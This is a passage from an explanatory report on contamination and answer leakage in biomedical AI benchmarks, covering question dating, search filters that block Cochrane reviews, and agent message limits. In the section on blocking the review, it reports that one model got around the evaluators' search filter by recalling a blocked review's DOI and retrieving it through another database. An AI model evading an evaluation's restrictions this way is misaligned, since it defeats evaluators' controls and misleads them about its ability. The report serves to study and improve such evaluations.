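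Builders can also rewrite public items by rephrasing the question, reordering the options or changing the numbers, so that a memorised answer no longer fits. The experiment with Pythia-160M suggests that rephrasing alone is a weak defence, because training on a paraphrase left about 70% as much trace as training on the exact text. Rewriting can introduce mistakes, as it did in the drafts of MedXpertQA.

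A lower score on reworded questions doesn't prove that the model had memorised the originals. In *BioPulse-QA*, Bhattarai, Keloth and colleagues (2026) reworded some of their questions and gave the models the source document each time. The F1 score of Llama 3.1 8B on trial records fell from 0.57 to 0.49, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's score on clinical guidelines rose from 0.65 to 0.80. Memorisation is an unlikely explanation for either change, since the models could use the source document. Before attributing a drop to memorisation, researchers should measure how much rewording affects scores on questions the model has never seen.

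### Questions newer than the model

A model can't have memorised a document that didn't exist when its training ended. BioPulse-QA has 2,280 question-and-answer pairs from 162 drug labels, trial records and guidelines dated between January 2024 and February 2025. Bhattarai and colleagues chose these dates to fall after December 2023, which they report as the training cut-off of the four models they tested. All four models were released after January 2024, so they could have been trained on some of these documents if the reported cut-off is wrong.

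A new document can also contain old facts. One sample question is about the starting dose of Iclusig, a leukaemia drug that American regulators first approved in 2012, so a model could have learned the answer from an earlier label. Bhattarai and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out contamination, because biomedical knowledge accumulates over decades. Contamination matters less on this benchmark than on most, since the models receive the document and mainly have to read it.

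Systematic reviews have the same weakness, because a review from 2026 may combine trials from the 1990s that the model has read, and an earlier version may have reached the same conclusion. The agents in EvidenceAgentBench may have relied on earlier versions, since they scored higher on questions whose conclusion hadn't changed than on questions with no earlier version. But three of the four agents also scored higher on the 11 questions whose conclusion had changed than on those with no earlier version, even though an old review would have misled them. Perhaps updated reviews cover better-known topics, which are easier to search for.

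Restricting a benchmark to new documents also makes it much smaller. SciConBench had 9,107 questions in January 2026, but only 268 came from reviews published after January 2025, the latest training cut-off among the closed models in its main test. Those 268 will also become too old as developers release models with later cut-offs.

Monthly updates are meant to solve this. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* describes an automated pipeline that finds new Cochrane reviews each month and replaces reviews that have newer versions. The pipeline writes a question from each review's stated objectives and splits the review's conclusions into facts. By October the benchmark had grown to 9,214 questions.

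In *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) similarly renew a benchmark of biology questions. They select papers by the date they entered PubMed rather than the journal's publication date, because the entry date is closer to when the text became public. They also note that a model that can search should see only material from before its release, or it could find the new paper.

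Renewal at this pace leaves experts little time to check each item. When two medical students checked 100 of SciConBench's questions, they judged 92% faithful to the source review's objectives. If that rate holds across the benchmark, over 700 questions misstate those objectives. One question asks about stem cell injections for knee arthritis and then how "a living systematic review approach" can keep the evidence current, because regular updating was among the review's listed objectives.

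Renewing the questions also makes scores harder to compare over time, because models tested in different months answer different questions. Benchmark builders can address this by rerunning a few older models on each new set.

### Blocking the review during a search

A clean-room evaluation lets an agent search but hides the source of the reference answer. SciConBench gives agents three tools, for Google searches, for opening web pages and for searching scientific papers, and filters what they return. It removes search results that:

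- come from Cochrane's own website
- have "Cochrane" or the title of a Cochrane review in their title
- appeared after the review in question

It also withholds any web page whose text contains the word "Cochrane" or the review's title. These rules remove some legitimate evidence, such as trial reports that cite an earlier Cochrane review.

The researchers checked 150 tool outputs by hand, half of which the filter had blocked. Their precision and recall figures imply that 70 of the 75 blocked outputs revealed the answer and five were harmless. Of the 75 that the filter let through, two contained an indirect leak, such as news coverage of the review, but none contained a Cochrane review itself.

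Two leaks in 75 matter because an agent typically makes many calls per question. If that rate is typical and leaks are independent, an agent that receives 12 unblocked outputs has about a 28% chance of seeing at least one leak. This estimate is very rough because it is based on only two leaks.

One model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, also got around the filter. It produced the DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) of a blocked review from memory, used the browsing tool to send it to the Europe PMC database, and retrieved the review. The researchers have since closed that route. The incident suggests that the model's training data included the review, or at least a reference to it, even though the test used recent reviews to avoid this. The training cut-off dates of DeepSeek V4 Pro and the other open-weight models aren't public.

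Factual F1 combines the accuracy and coverage of an answer's facts. In the main test of eight systems, it fell by 0.020 to 0.172 when the filter was on. The table shows five of those systems and GLM-5.2, an open-weight model tested separately.

| System | No search | Open search | Cochrane blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-deep-research | not tested | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.298 | 0.469 | 0.320 |
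| GPT-5.1 | 0.332 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.291 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| Sonar Reasoning Pro | not tested | 0.392 | 0.220 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.239 | 0.213 | 0.194 |

Sonar Reasoning Pro had the largest drop, 0.172, but it couldn't use SciConBench's tools. The researchers had to rely on search filters from Perplexity, the model's maker, and describe this as a "best-effort" version of the test. Excluding this result would barely change the range, because o3-deep-research dropped by 0.170.

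With Cochrane blocked, GPT-5.1 did slightly worse than with no search, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GLM-5.2 did only slightly better. For these models, nearly all the benefit of searching came from material that the filter removes, rather than from the trials and other papers that were still available.

The best blocked score in the main test was 0.337, from o3-deep-research. In September 2026, GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411 on a newer set of 185 reviews, while the other six models in that round scored between 0.299 and 0.324. Because the sets differ, the rise from 0.337 to 0.411 isn't an exact measure of progress, but GPT-6.1 Sol clearly led the models tested on the same set. The newer set starts with reviews from July 2025, so a model trained in 2026 could have seen the earliest of them.

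Systems could score poorly even with access to the review. With nothing blocked, OpenEvidence scored 0.522, Google AI Overview 0.384 and Google AI Mode 0.361. Reviews of interventions were harder than other kinds, such as reviews of prognosis, for all but one system. Intervention reviews made up 238 of the 268 reviews, so the scores mostly reflect claims about interventions, which are the claims that matter here.

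### Running out of messages

EvidenceAgentBench uses a stricter block on 40 of its 65 questions. The tools return only records from before the date on which the reviewers searched for trials, and they hide all Cochrane reviews. No agent retrieved the review in any of the 160 runs. Mean scores had been 0.839 to 0.895 with open search on all 65 questions, and they fell to 0.320 to 0.570. The table compares the two conditions on the same 40 questions:

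| Agent | Open search | Review hidden | Runs with an answer | Mean when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3.5 Super | 0.880 | 0.570 | 39 of 40 | 0.584 |
| Qwen3.8 | 0.869 | 0.434 | 31 of 40 | 0.560 |
| Muse Glimmer | 0.884 | 0.432 | 27 of 40 | 0.640 |
| Ornith 1.5 | 0.822 | 0.320 | 20 of 40 | 0.621 |

In 43 of the 160 runs, the agent never submitted an answer and scored little or nothing. These agents kept rewording their searches until they reached the 40-message limit, making a median of 22 searches but only three requests to read abstracts. Nemotron ranked first largely because it nearly always submitted an answer before the limit. Muse Glimmer and Ornith scored higher than Nemotron on the answers they submitted, though they may have failed to finish the hardest questions.

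Gumus then raised the limit from 40 messages to 80 and reran the other three agents on the 24 questions where any agent had run out. Muse Glimmer's mean rose from 0.275 to 0.569, about level with Nemotron's 0.562 on the same questions with 40 messages. Ornith's rose from 0.113 to 0.400. Qwen3.8's rose only from 0.379 to 0.451, which could be chance. The rerun also allowed more time and a longer context, and a software update had changed one sampling setting, so the gains may not all come from the higher message limit. Chance also contributed, since 15 of the 42 runs that had hit the limit finished within 40 messages on the second attempt. Nemotron's clear lead is therefore not a reliable sign that it is better at weighing evidence.

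### Leakage or a harder task

Extra messages closed only part of the gap. On those 24 questions, the three agents had averaged between 0.804 and 0.884 with open search, far above their scores with 80 messages. The rest of the gap can't be attributed to leakage alone, because hiding the review removes legitimate evidence along with the finished answer and turns a reading task into a research task.

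Hiding the review can make some points impossible to earn. Without it, agents almost never gave an estimate consistent with the reviewers' figure. Gumus's AI coder examined 17 failed answers and found that ten stated a lower certainty than the reviewers had, although in all ten the agent had faithfully reported the evidence it could see. Gumus concludes that nobody knows the highest score an agent could reach without the review. SciConBench has the same problem, because the review shows an agent which outcomes the reviewers thought worth mentioning.

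The open-search score may be more relevant to someone choosing a tool. Doctors can read Cochrane reviews, and a tool that finds the latest review and reports it accurately does what they need. The blocked score matters when no review exists yet, or when new trials have made the existing one out of date.

To separate leakage from difficulty, researchers could add a condition that hides the review but supplies the full reports of every trial it included. Suppose an agent scores 0.88 with open search, 0.57 with the review hidden, and 0.75 with the review hidden but the trials supplied. The 0.18 difference between the last two scores is the effect of having to find the trials. The 0.13 difference between 0.88 and 0.75 is the advantage of having the reviewers' synthesis. Every condition would need a message limit high enough for agents to finish.

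That 0.13 could still include points that nobody could earn without the review. Having experts answer the same questions from the same trials would show how many. If they also scored about 0.75, the agent's synthesis would be as good as theirs by this measure, and the 0.13 would be weak evidence about its ability.

Researchers could test for copying more directly by reversing a review's conclusion in an offline copy of the literature and leaving the trial reports unchanged. An agent that repeats the reversed conclusion is relying on the review, while one that notices the conflict with the trials has at least checked it. Repeating the conclusion wouldn't always be a fault, because doctors also trust Cochrane reviews without rereading every trial. But the share of answers that changed with the review would measure how much of the open-search score comes from copying.
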